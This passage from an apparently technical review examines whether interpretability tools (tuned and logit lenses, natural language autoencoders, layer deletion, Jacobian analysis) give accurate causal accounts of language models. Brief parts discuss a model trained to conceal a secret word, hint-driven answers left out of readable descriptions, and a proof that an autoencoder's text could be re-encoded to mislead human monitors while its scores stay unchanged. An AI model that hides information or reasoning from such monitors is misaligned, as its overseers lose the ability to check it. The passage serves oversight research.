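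$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(h \text{ with } v \text{ erased})\big)\big].$$

The algorithm searches for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased each direction in the model, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model.

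This is evidence about mechanism that lens scores can't provide, because the experimenters altered the states that the later layers processed. The result makes it unlikely that the tuned lens mostly relies on incidental correlations. For the accuracy claim, it supports one part of a causal account by showing that these directions at this layer affect the output.

The test is much less informative about the size of the effect, because a rank correlation would stay the same if every direction had 50 times as much influence on the model as on the lens. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so an explanation can also go wrong in directions that barely affect the lens.

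In a second experiment, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's component in them with the one from a randomly chosen input. They then compared the resulting change in the lens's prediction with the change in the model's. The two changes were more alike at later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. But they measured similarity by cosine, which compares the directions of the changes and ignores their sizes. A bound on explanation error depends on the ratio of those sizes. The cosine could be 1 even if the intervention doubled a word's odds according to the lens and multiplied them by a thousand in the model.

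The network constructed in the previous section would pass the erasure test, even though it amplifies an error in its hidden coordinate $u$ about 2,000-fold. Because $u$ is zero on all data, its average is also zero, and erasing it changes neither the lens's output nor the model's. The readable coordinate $r$ influences both outputs equally, so the influences measured on the lens and on the model would agree perfectly.

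In the version with two copies of a fact, $p$ and $q$, the result would depend on which direction the search picks. The lens ignores both copies, so after $r$ the algorithm's criterion doesn't favor any direction in their plane. Erasing $p + q$ keeps the copies equal and leaves the output unchanged, but erasing $p$ alone makes them differ, and the later layers amplify the difference. The test can therefore detect a sensitive mechanism outside the lens's own directions only if the search happens to pick a direction that makes the copies differ.

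### Readings from Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (May 2026) shows how far two lenses can disagree about the same states. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni trained tuned lenses on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On separate text, they counted how often the lens's top candidate was the token the model finally ranked first.

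They divided each network into three phases based on how the directions most strongly corrected by the learned lens change from layer to layer. The percentages below are approximate.

| Phase | Average share of depth | Learned lens has the final token first | Logit lens has the final token first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% of positions, rising to 35% | 1% |
| 2 | 59% | rising to 56% | 3–10% |
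| 3 | 21% | rising further | 30–50% |

The starting figure of 20% comes from the paper's abstract. Its results section gives 28% to 33% at the first layer, so the figure would rise little during the first phase. Either way, the logit lens almost never recovers the final token in roughly the first four fifths of the network, while the learned lens recovers it at a third to a half of positions for much of that stretch. Someone with only the logit lens might conclude that these models' predictions form abruptly near the end, but with the learned lens the candidates appear to narrow gradually.

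Kongmanee (2025) rightly concludes in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* that a poor logit-lens reading does not mean the answer cannot be decoded from that layer.

Lombardo and colleagues also found that each layer's update is nearly orthogonal to the residual stream it is added to. This is a weak constraint, and it doesn't guarantee that layers leave existing information undisturbed. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so even unrelated vectors should be nearly orthogonal. Near-orthogonality also doesn't limit the update's length, which increased up to tenfold in the last phase.

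It also doesn't limit how errors grow. Suppose a network has two coordinates, and each layer rotates the current state by 90 degrees, multiplies it by 0.46, and adds the result to the state. Each update is exactly orthogonal to the state, yet each layer stretches every distance by a factor of 1.1, so an explanation's errors would grow as fast as in the earlier 80-layer example.

### What a trained lens can add

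Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's own output so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model has. A lens trained on correct answers might solve the task by itself. Their choice removes that problem, but the lens may still compute something at layer 5 that the model computes only at layer 20.

Suppose a state at layer 5 contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in separate coordinates, and layer 20 adds them to get a word's score. An affine lens can also add them, and would then give the final score at layer 5, fifteen layers before the model calculates it. The prediction would be correct, but anyone who took it as a description of layer 5 would place the addition in the wrong part of the network.

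Some of the early agreement in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 could come from what the lens itself learned in training. At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little beyond the current token. For the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose states have 1,536 dimensions, the lens's matrix has about 2.4 million entries and was trained on 226 million tokens. The lens may simply have learned which words commonly follow which, such as "States" after "United", and the model's final prediction will often be the same common word.

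Lombardo and colleagues interpret the early agreement differently. They propose that the first layers place several candidate words in the residual stream in superposition, meaning that the candidates share overlapping directions, and that later layers select among them. They describe their evidence as correlational and say that interventions on the model could strengthen it. Under either explanation, a learned lens would work in early layers and a logit lens would not. One could distinguish the explanations by training the same kind of lens on the token embeddings, before any layer has acted.

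The Jacobian lens uses average derivatives instead of training on the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a reading from Sonnet 4.5 after the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." Roughly the first third of the network gave mostly noise. In the middle layers, the top words included "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", and the next token dominated the readings only in the last few layers. Here the intermediate readings do not approach the next token step by step, because they concern something else for most of the network's depth.

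The Jacobian lens does not work equally well everywhere. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, the logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the Jacobian lens, which averages over effects on all later tokens, not just the next one. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens will be useful mainly for generating hypotheses and will produce many false positives.

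What "the answer is readable at layer 10" means therefore always depends on the lens. It may mean that the model's own readout decodes the answer from that layer's state, that a trained matrix can derive it from the state, or that the state tends to make the model output it at some later point.

### Readers that produce text

Newer tools describe a state in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single state vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reproduction is close. An NLA outputs text instead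 of a predicted distribution, so it is not strictly a lens, but people read its descriptions as accounts of what the model is doing.

The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it always returns the average state. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the typical error is about 55% of the typical distance between a state and the average state, because the unexplained 0.3 is a ratio of squared distances and its square root is about 0.55. A causal account that used the reconstruction to describe one layer would start with an error of that size.

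Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction score does not make a description an explanation. They imagine a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the state, which may be enough for reconstruction. The second part describes what the state does. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false statement that changed the reconstructed vector just as little, would barely change the score. Only an intervention on the state could show which version is right.

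An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, published earlier in 2026, supports this. NLA training normally begins with Claude's guesses about what the model is thinking as it processes a passage. The experimenters told Claude to write false guesses instead, then trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained NLA. Only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, but the normal NLA's rate was also low, at 7.6%.

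One likely reason is that both NLAs usually named the last token correctly. A third NLA, whose initial training used only the paragraph about the last token, still explained 67% of the variance. These were small NLAs with little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims more often. 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were true, although it explained only 61% of the variance.

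Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule this problem out. If the verbalizer replaces its words according to a fixed code and the reconstructor decodes them before reconstructing, the reconstructions and their scores stay the same. But a person reading the text would take it to mean something different and possibly false.

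The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from interventions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already performed. At the end of the first line of a couplet, an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number. This result is harder to dismiss as pushing a word into the output, because the model answered with a number, not the edited word.

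Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the model's choice in such cases. They object that it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers, since all three would respond to the edit in the same way. This disagreement matters less for the accuracy claim, because a causal account has to predict the effect of a change, whatever the state is called. By that standard, the edits are evidence for the descriptions, although a success rate of about half in the rhyming experiment is far from a worst-case guarantee. This evidence comes entirely from running the model after the edit, so the reconstruction score adds nothing to it.

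NLAs recover content that is hard to get in other ways. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied an NLA to the difference between a normal model's states and those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models they tested. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to name a blog author's age group, the historical period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own states than when given the text.

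The results are worse for questions about what the model would have done otherwise. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions in which a symbol marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they ran it again without the symbol to see whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the symbol had caused the error. The judge's performance rose during the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving, and none of the improvements to the NLA's design raised it.

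Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the states may contain little information about such counterfactuals. But in Denamganaï's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a linear classifier could detect from the state whether a hint had caused the answer. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information. Output from the logit lens did not help much either. The two studies used different models and tasks, but Denamganaï's result shows that a state can contain causally relevant information that its readable description leaves out.

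*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines "faithfulness" more narrowly, as the truth of individual claims in a description. The definition explicitly excludes whether the description captures the model's downstream computation.

### What a good reading establishes

A lens score measures correlation in a broad sense, namely how closely the lens's predictions match the model's across states that the model reached undisturbed. If the KL divergence between them averages 0.02 in natural-log units, the probabilities they give to any word or group of words differ by at most 0.1 on average. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference to the square root of half the divergence. This bound holds for text like the test data and allows large differences at a few positions.

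Tuned-lens readings are good enough for some practical purposes. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of readings to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to make a model misbehave. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. A simpler statistic, computed from a middle layer without any lens, did about as well overall.

A good reading can also refute a causal account. If the logit lens already ranks "yen" first at layer 12, an account in which no information about the yen enters the state before layer 20 is wrong. A trained lens supports this conclusion less firmly, because it may have computed the currency from information about Japan. A researcher can also apply a lens to the state that an account predicts at layer 12 and compare the reading with the one from the real state. If the readings differ, the states differ too, so the account is already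 wrong by that layer, although matching readings don't rule out errors in directions that the lens ignores.

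## Small layer updates and experiments that remove layers

Unlike lens readings, experiments that skip layers, reorder them or move the state elsewhere change a model's computation, and language models often keep working afterward. Together with measurements showing that most layers change the residual stream only slightly, these experiments are the best evidence that errors stay small as they pass through a model.

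### The size of each update

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the residual stream state to which the layer adds it, $\lVert f_\ell(h_\ell)\rVert / \lVert h_\ell\rVert$. They studied several Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions. In the 70B model, this ratio stayed roughly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention.

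The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. Through much of the first half of the layers, the updates pointed partly against the residual stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. In the second half they pointed partly along it, strengthening what was already there. Logit-lens readings also began to approach the final prediction around the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. Qwen 3 32B was an exception because it used all its layers, and the early ones contributed less than the late ones.

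Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same general pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But the depth at which refinement seems to start depends on the measure. In the largest base model, tested on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, the updates began to strengthen the residual stream at 69% of the model's depth, while the logit lens's KL divergence fell below half its maximum only at 95%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the transition measured by KL divergence came at 75% of depth on HellaSwag and at 7% on GSM8K.

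The architecture accounts for part of the drop in contributions. Each layer normalizes its input, so before training all layers produce updates of about the same length. The residual stream grows as these updates accumulate, so later layers change it by a smaller proportion. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages that.

Accumulation also makes the states of different layers look alike. Suppose every update has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 40 layers the state has length 6.3, so the next update is only 16% as long as the state. The states before and after that update have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though the layers write unrelated updates.

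Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how much similarity between layers to expect from accumulation alone. Their score uses the similarity between every pair of layers to estimate how many distinct states a model passes through, and ranges from 1 to the number of layers $L$. Models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low score is not evidence of unused layers. Even completely unrelated updates would give a score of $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below this value, largely because their updates were correlated.

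### Continuity in single units

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied the individual numbers, or "units", that make up the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 units per token. They recorded each unit at the last token of 1,000 text samples, before every attention step and every MLP, for a total of 64 stages. A unit's values at one stage were strongly correlated with its values at the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and increasing with depth.

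This continuity is weak evidence about whether errors grow, because correlation ignores changes of scale. If every layer multiplied a unit's activation by 1.1, the correlation between neighboring layers would be 1, but any difference in that activation between two inputs would grow exponentially with depth.

In the same study, Fernando and Guitchounts report what they call unstable periodic orbits. They plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from stage to stage and counted the path's rotations. The average was 10.74, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. Many of the paths spiraled outward.

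The measurement doesn't establish sensitivity, although the name suggests it. Any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls traces loops in such a plot, because the path moves right while the quantity rises and left while it falls. An orbit is unstable if nearby paths move away from it, and a single path spiraling outward doesn't show what nearby paths do.

Fernando and Guitchounts also found the two directions in which the model's states vary most, laid out a grid of points in that plane, and replaced the state at a chosen layer with each point in turn. The state tended to move back toward its usual path after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far from it after replacements at layers 0 and 31.

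The recovery in the middle layers suggests that the model damps some large errors. However, the plots show only two of 4,096 dimensions, so an error could shrink in this plane while growing outside it. All the disturbed runs also used the same sentence as input. Fernando and Guitchounts note that such jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes.

### What addition allows one to predict

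A disturbance would be easy to follow if the layers' additive updates meant that its effects were additive too. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why they don't. Suppose someone adds a vector $v$ to the state just before layer $q$. If $h'$ denotes the disturbed states, then the state after $n$ layers is

$$h'_n = h_n + v + \sum_{j=q}^{n-1}\big[f_j(h'_j) - f_j(h_j)\big].$$

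The vector $v$ remains in the sum, but every later layer now receives a different input and may write something different. The bracketed terms are the later layers' responses. They depend on the nonlinear steps in the MLPs and normalization and, through attention, on information from other tokens. Knowing that the original state was a sum of updates doesn't help predict these responses.

Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections can also be described as a sum, in which the latest layer has weight 1 and all earlier layers have weight 0. Being a sum of layer outputs therefore does not make a network linear in a useful sense, since every network can be described that way.

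Hewitt acknowledges that added vectors often carry through to later layers predictably, perhaps because residual connections make such behavior easier to learn. But Hewitt argues that researchers have to show this for each method and can't infer it from the architecture.

Removing a layer is the special case of the formula where $v$ is the negative of the layer's update. Layer-removal experiments therefore measure the bracketed terms for one disturbance at each layer.

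### Skipping, deleting and swapping layers

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed, relative to its normal size:

$$\frac{\lVert f_j(h'_j) - f_j(h_j)\rVert}{\lVert f_j(h_j)\rVert}.$$

They took the largest value over all positions and prompts, which is closer to a worst case than an average, but they used only ten prompts. Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the contributions of later layers considerably, and skipping one in the second half changed them much less. When they skipped a layer only for earlier tokens, most layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens.

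Yet removing late layers changed the prediction at the current token about as much as removing early ones. Later layers barely responded to the removal, so the output changed mainly because the removed layers' own contributions were missing. This is good evidence that a disturbance as large as a layer's update doesn't grow much as it passes through the second half of the model. But an explanation's early errors also pass through the first half, where layers respond strongly to one another.

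In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighboring layers, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. The models had 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining the models, they compared each altered model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens of text.

When the deleted or swapped layers were away from the ends of the network, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original top predictions. Models with more layers were more robust, and swapping did less damage than deleting. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models, though not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let a model form many shallow subnetworks that work in parallel, so losing one does limited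 harm.

They also propose that inference has four stages. Early layers combine tokens into words and names (detokenization), and the next layers build features of the context (feature engineering). After about the midpoint, many components together turn these features into candidate words (prediction ensembling), and the last layers suppress unlikely candidates (residual sharpening).

Later work keeps the idea of stages but changes the details. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes three stages, starting with mixing information across tokens and ending with refining the prediction. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) treats stages as coarse summaries of components that do not all change at the same time. Lad and colleagues had also warned that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that individual tokens may follow different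 paths. Stages are therefore too coarse to predict the effect of a particular intervention.

The difference between swapping and deleting is informative about sensitivity. Let $a$ and $b$ be neighboring layers with updates $f_a$ and $f_b$. Subtracting the state after the swapped pair from the state after the normal pair leaves

$$\big[f_b(h+f_a(h)) - f_b(h)\big] - \big[f_a(h+f_b(h)) - f_a(h)\big].$$

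When two adjacent layers are swapped, their original updates appear in both orders and cancel in the comparison, leaving only the difference between each layer's response to the other's update. A harmless swap therefore suggests that these responses are small. But the swap tests each layer only in the direction of its neighbor's update, and the two responses can cancel each other. If all layers are identical, swapping any two of them changes nothing, no matter how strongly they amplify errors.

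*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) shows that a model's tolerance of one alteration is a poor guide to its tolerance of another. In some models, averaging the weights of two layers changed the output enormously even though each layer could replace the other with little damage. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, deleting a layer chosen by the similarity of the layers' states raised perplexity by 9.6%, while deleting one chosen by how little harm a swap did raised it by only 2.5%. Similar states did not reliably identify a layer that could be removed with little damage.

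Robustness also varies between kinds of transformer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined models that make predictions from tables of data. Their layers contribute incrementally, as in language models, but swapping layers harms them considerably more. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that a language model that runs the same group of layers repeatedly was also more fragile than an ordinary one. Swapping two-layer blocks clearly reduced its performance on predicting words and tracking variables. A model can therefore make gradual progress across layers and still be sensitive to their order.

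### Compensation by later layers

A model's output may change little when part of the model is removed, either because that part was unimportant or because later layers compensated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguished these possibilities using 1,209 factual prompts and a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct contribution to the top word's score with how much that score actually fell.

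The score often fell by much less than the removed layer's direct contribution. A later attention layer increased its contribution, and later MLPs that normally lower the top word's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses offset about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off components during training), so training with missing components cannot explain these responses. Early layers contributed almost nothing directly to the score, but removing them had large effects because later layers depended on them.

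Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that later parts of a model can compensate when a single attention head, one of the separate units within an attention layer, is removed. They found this across ordinary text and several model families, but the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later parts overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the score of the correct word.

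Part of this effect, possibly 30%, came from normalization. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, and normalization then scales up everything that remains. If the vector becomes 2% shorter, a score of 15 rises by about 0.3 even if no other component changes its output.

Compensation limits how much removing a component changes the model's output, but it can also make an explanation less accurate. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. An account that describes the head correctly but leaves out the compensation predicts a fall of 0.5, so it is wrong by 0.3. The account has to include the compensation because it is part of the mechanism.

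The compensation may be more regular than it first appeared. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examined how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge factual statements true or false. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied these neurons' signal in steps rather than simply deleting the neurons. At a dose of 1, a neuron keeps its normal value. At 0, it takes the midpoint between its values on the true and false versions of a statement, and at $-1$ it takes its value from the opposite version.

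The later components' contributions changed almost in a straight line with the dose. If these components switched on only when a part was missing, their contributions would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded reliably, with 52 opposing the altered signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposing components, which they call counterweights, already oppose the signal in the undisturbed model, and that deletion only removes what they were opposing.

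This is better evidence of damping than a deletion alone, because a linear counterweight opposes small changes as well as large ones. But it applies only to changes in one or two important neurons, and the responses leveled off when the dose went well beyond $-1$. The high share of counterweights may also be unrepresentative, since the experimenters selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

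*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether any sufficiently damaging removal activates the same backups. It compared removing three particular attention heads with removing 16 other sets of heads that did similar damage. A score based on how later components responded identified the known backup heads with an accuracy of about 0.94 after the three heads were removed, and 0.40 after the other removals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These backups therefore respond to the loss of specific information, and may not correct other errors of the same size.

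### Judging an explanation by deletion

In the error recursion, deleting a layer is equivalent to using a causal account that is exact for every other layer but wrongly sets this one's update to zero. The new error is therefore the layer's entire update. When the model still gives the same answer, the later layers have not amplified this error enough to change it. This is meaningful evidence about error growth, because a careful account should usually have a smaller error at any single layer.

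But the same result makes the output a poor test of what the layer does. If "this layer does nothing" gives the right top prediction for 95% of tokens, many other false descriptions could do equally well. Suppose a layer copies a person's name from an earlier token, but a researcher describes it as correcting the grammar. If later layers can recover the name in another way, the model's answer will be the same under either description. Only the intermediate states, or an intervention that also blocks the other route, could show that the researcher's description is wrong.

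The constructed network with the hidden coordinate passes the deletion test perfectly, despite its sensitivity. Its layers add nothing when the network runs on the data, so removing or swapping them leaves the output unchanged. Deletion disturbs a model only in the directions in which its layers normally write, but an explanation can be wrong about other directions.

An explanation can also be wrong about many layers at once. Garcia chose which layers to delete from Qwen3-8B by how little harm swapping them did. Deleting one layer raised perplexity by 2.5%, and deleting three raised it by 10.2%. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a general knowledge test but hurt math performance. Csordás and colleagues also report that earlier studies of skipping and swapping layers found the same exception for math. Models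 that tolerate these changes on questions with several routes to the answer may not tolerate them on problems where each step depends on the last.

Averages also understate the damage on some prompts. Garcia copied layer 4's weights into layer 6 of GPT-2 Medium and layer 6's weights into layer 4, one at a time, and measured the change on 100 prompts. The mean KL divergence was 0.042, but on the worst prompt it was 1.00. Likewise, if 95% of top predictions stay the same, one in twenty changes. Under a worst-case version of the accuracy claim, each of those changes would be a failure unless the account predicted it.

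Deleting part of a model is a much stronger test of an explanation if researchers must first use the explanation to predict the result. For an attention head, they would have to predict how far the correct word's score falls, which later components respond, and for which tokens the top prediction changes. The explanation can fail this test even if the model's answer stays the same.

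## How small disturbances grow through trained models

Deleting a layer disturbs a model in one direction, by the amount that the layer normally writes. A Jacobian describes the effects of tiny disturbances in all directions, including the one that the network amplifies most. A worst-case bound on explanation error has to cover that direction. Several groups have computed Jacobians for trained language models or followed small disturbances through them. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the groups measured different quantities.

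### The most stretched direction in two small models

Farid measured Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-160M, which has 12. Pythia's developers published checkpoints saved during training, so Farid could compare the untrained networks with the finished ones. Farid treated each layer as a map from the residual stream across all 16 tokens of a text to the residual stream one layer later, and averaged the results over eight short prompts.

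Farid used power iteration to find the largest singular value. This method starts with a random nudge, then repeatedly passes it forward through the Jacobian and back through its transpose, rescaling it each time. The nudge gradually turns toward the direction that the layer stretches most. Farid used ten rounds, which may be too few to reach that direction, so the measured stretches are more likely to be too low than too high.

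For single layers, Farid reports a relative exponent, which is the logarithm of the largest stretch minus the logarithm of the growth in the residual stream's length. Zero means that the most stretched disturbance grew by the same factor as the state. Averaged over the layers, the relative exponent rose during training from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one. A typical trained layer therefore stretches a disturbance in its most sensitive direction about nine or ten times as much as it lengthens the state.

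The whole-network exponent, which does include the growth of the state, rose much less. In Pythia-70M it stayed between 1.11 and 1.18 from step 4,000 of 143,000 onward. The last two rows of the table give approximate growth factors calculated from Farid's figures.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent of a layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
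| Whole-network exponent, per layer | 0.87 | 1.11–1.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment ratio | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Largest stretch by the whole network | 190 | 800–1,200 | 220 | 1,100 |
| Product of the layers' largest stretches | 2,400 | 100–350 million | 32,000 | 50 trillion |

The two trained models have very different exponents but nearly the same total growth, about a thousandfold, because the larger model has twice as many layers. Training by gradient descent increased the largest stretch four- to sixfold in both models, which weakens the argument that gradient descent can only produce insensitive networks. The evidence is limited to two small models and short prompts, and Farid leaves open whether the pattern holds at scale.

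### Why the layers' stretches do not multiply

The product in the last row is an upper bound, which the network would reach only if the directions that each layer stretches most lined up. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 20 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their largest stretches is 400, but no disturbance grows by more than a factor of about 20.

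Farid's alignment ratio is the logarithm of the whole network's largest stretch divided by the logarithm of the product of the individual layers' largest stretches. It would be 1 if the layers' sensitive directions matched perfectly. Training made each layer more sensitive but lowered the ratio to 0.36 and 0.22, which means the sensitive directions matched less well.

This makes layer-by-layer error bounds very loose. The earlier error recursion multiplies the layers' stretch factors, which average about 14 in the trained Pythia-160M, but the measured stretch of the whole network is equivalent to a factor of only 1.8 per layer. For an error of 0.001 in the embeddings, the recursion allows a final error of 50 billion, while the measured stretch gives about 1. The smaller figure describes tiny disturbances around eight prompts, so it isn't a proven bound, but it shows how much tighter a bound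 can be when it treats several layers together.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, found similar misalignment in the larger models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They computed each layer's full Jacobian on 1,000 text samples and compared the 64 output directions that carry one layer's most stretched disturbances with the 64 input directions that the next layer stretches most. The overlap was at or near the level expected for random directions, 1.6% in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo, the overlap was just as low before training, so architecture explains much of the misalignment there.

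### Growth relative to the state

The thousandfold stretch in the Pythia models includes the growth of the residual stream. Subtracting Farid's relative exponents from the layers' full exponents implies that the state became roughly 100 to 300 times longer between the first layer and the last. Relative to the state's length, even the most stretched disturbance therefore grew by no more than about ten times. These estimates are rough because they combine rounded averages.

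The thousandfold figure applies if the accuracy claim bounds the absolute distance between the predicted state and the real one. If the claim concerns the output, the relative figure is more informative, because the model normalizes the final state before computing the output from it.

The relative figure may still understate the problem for some tokens. Farid measured the length of all 16 tokens' vectors together, and cites work showing that a few activations in language models are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If one token's vector makes up most of the total length, a disturbance that is large relative to another token's vector can still be small relative to the whole state.

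### Which components expand and which contract

*Chaos in reason* examined the components of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately. The largest factor by which the MLP could stretch a small disturbance exceeded 1 in every layer. For a disturbance in a random direction, the average squared stretch also exceeded 1, except in the first few layers. The same analysis of Phi-4-mini-instruct gave qualitatively identical results.

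Attention expanded disturbances in every layer too. A change in one token's vector can pass to later tokens that attend to it. It can also alter the attention weights, so the model may draw on different tokens than before. This second effect would disappear if each token attended to exactly one other token with full weight, but the researchers found attention spread over many tokens throughout the network.

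The most that attention stretched a disturbance increased roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Copying can produce this pattern. If 100 tokens copy a disturbance from one token, the total disturbance becomes ten times as long. Farid's 16-token prompts might therefore understate the growth in longer texts.

Normalization works against the expansion. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square size $S$. This removes the part of a small disturbance that points along the vector and divides the rest by $S$. If $S$ is 10, a perpendicular disturbance of length 0.1 reaches the next component with length 0.01. Where the vector is still short and $S$ is below 1, the division enlarges the perpendicular part.

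In most current language models, normalization acts only on the copy of the stream that attention or the MLP reads. The disturbance in the stream itself passes on at full length, and normalization limits what the component adds to it. If $\delta$ is the disturbance and $J$ the Jacobian of the component together with its normalization, the squared length afterward is

$$\lVert \delta + J\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 + 2\,\delta^\top J\delta.$$

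The last term depends on the direction of the component's response. If the response is half as long as the disturbance, the disturbance grows to 1.5 times its original length when the two point the same way, grows to 1.12 times when they are perpendicular, and shrinks to half when they point opposite ways. A layer can therefore shrink a disturbance in the stream only by responding against it, and normalization does not ensure that it will.

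### Normalization in looped models

Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, proved a stronger effect of normalization for a different design. Their models apply the same attention block repeatedly and normalize the entire state after each step. Let $R$ be the shortest length of any token's vector before normalization, $A$ the largest stretch of attention, $\eta$ the step size and $\gamma$ the largest of the learned scale factors. The largest stretch of a step is then at most

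$$\frac{\gamma}{R}\,(1 + \eta A).$$

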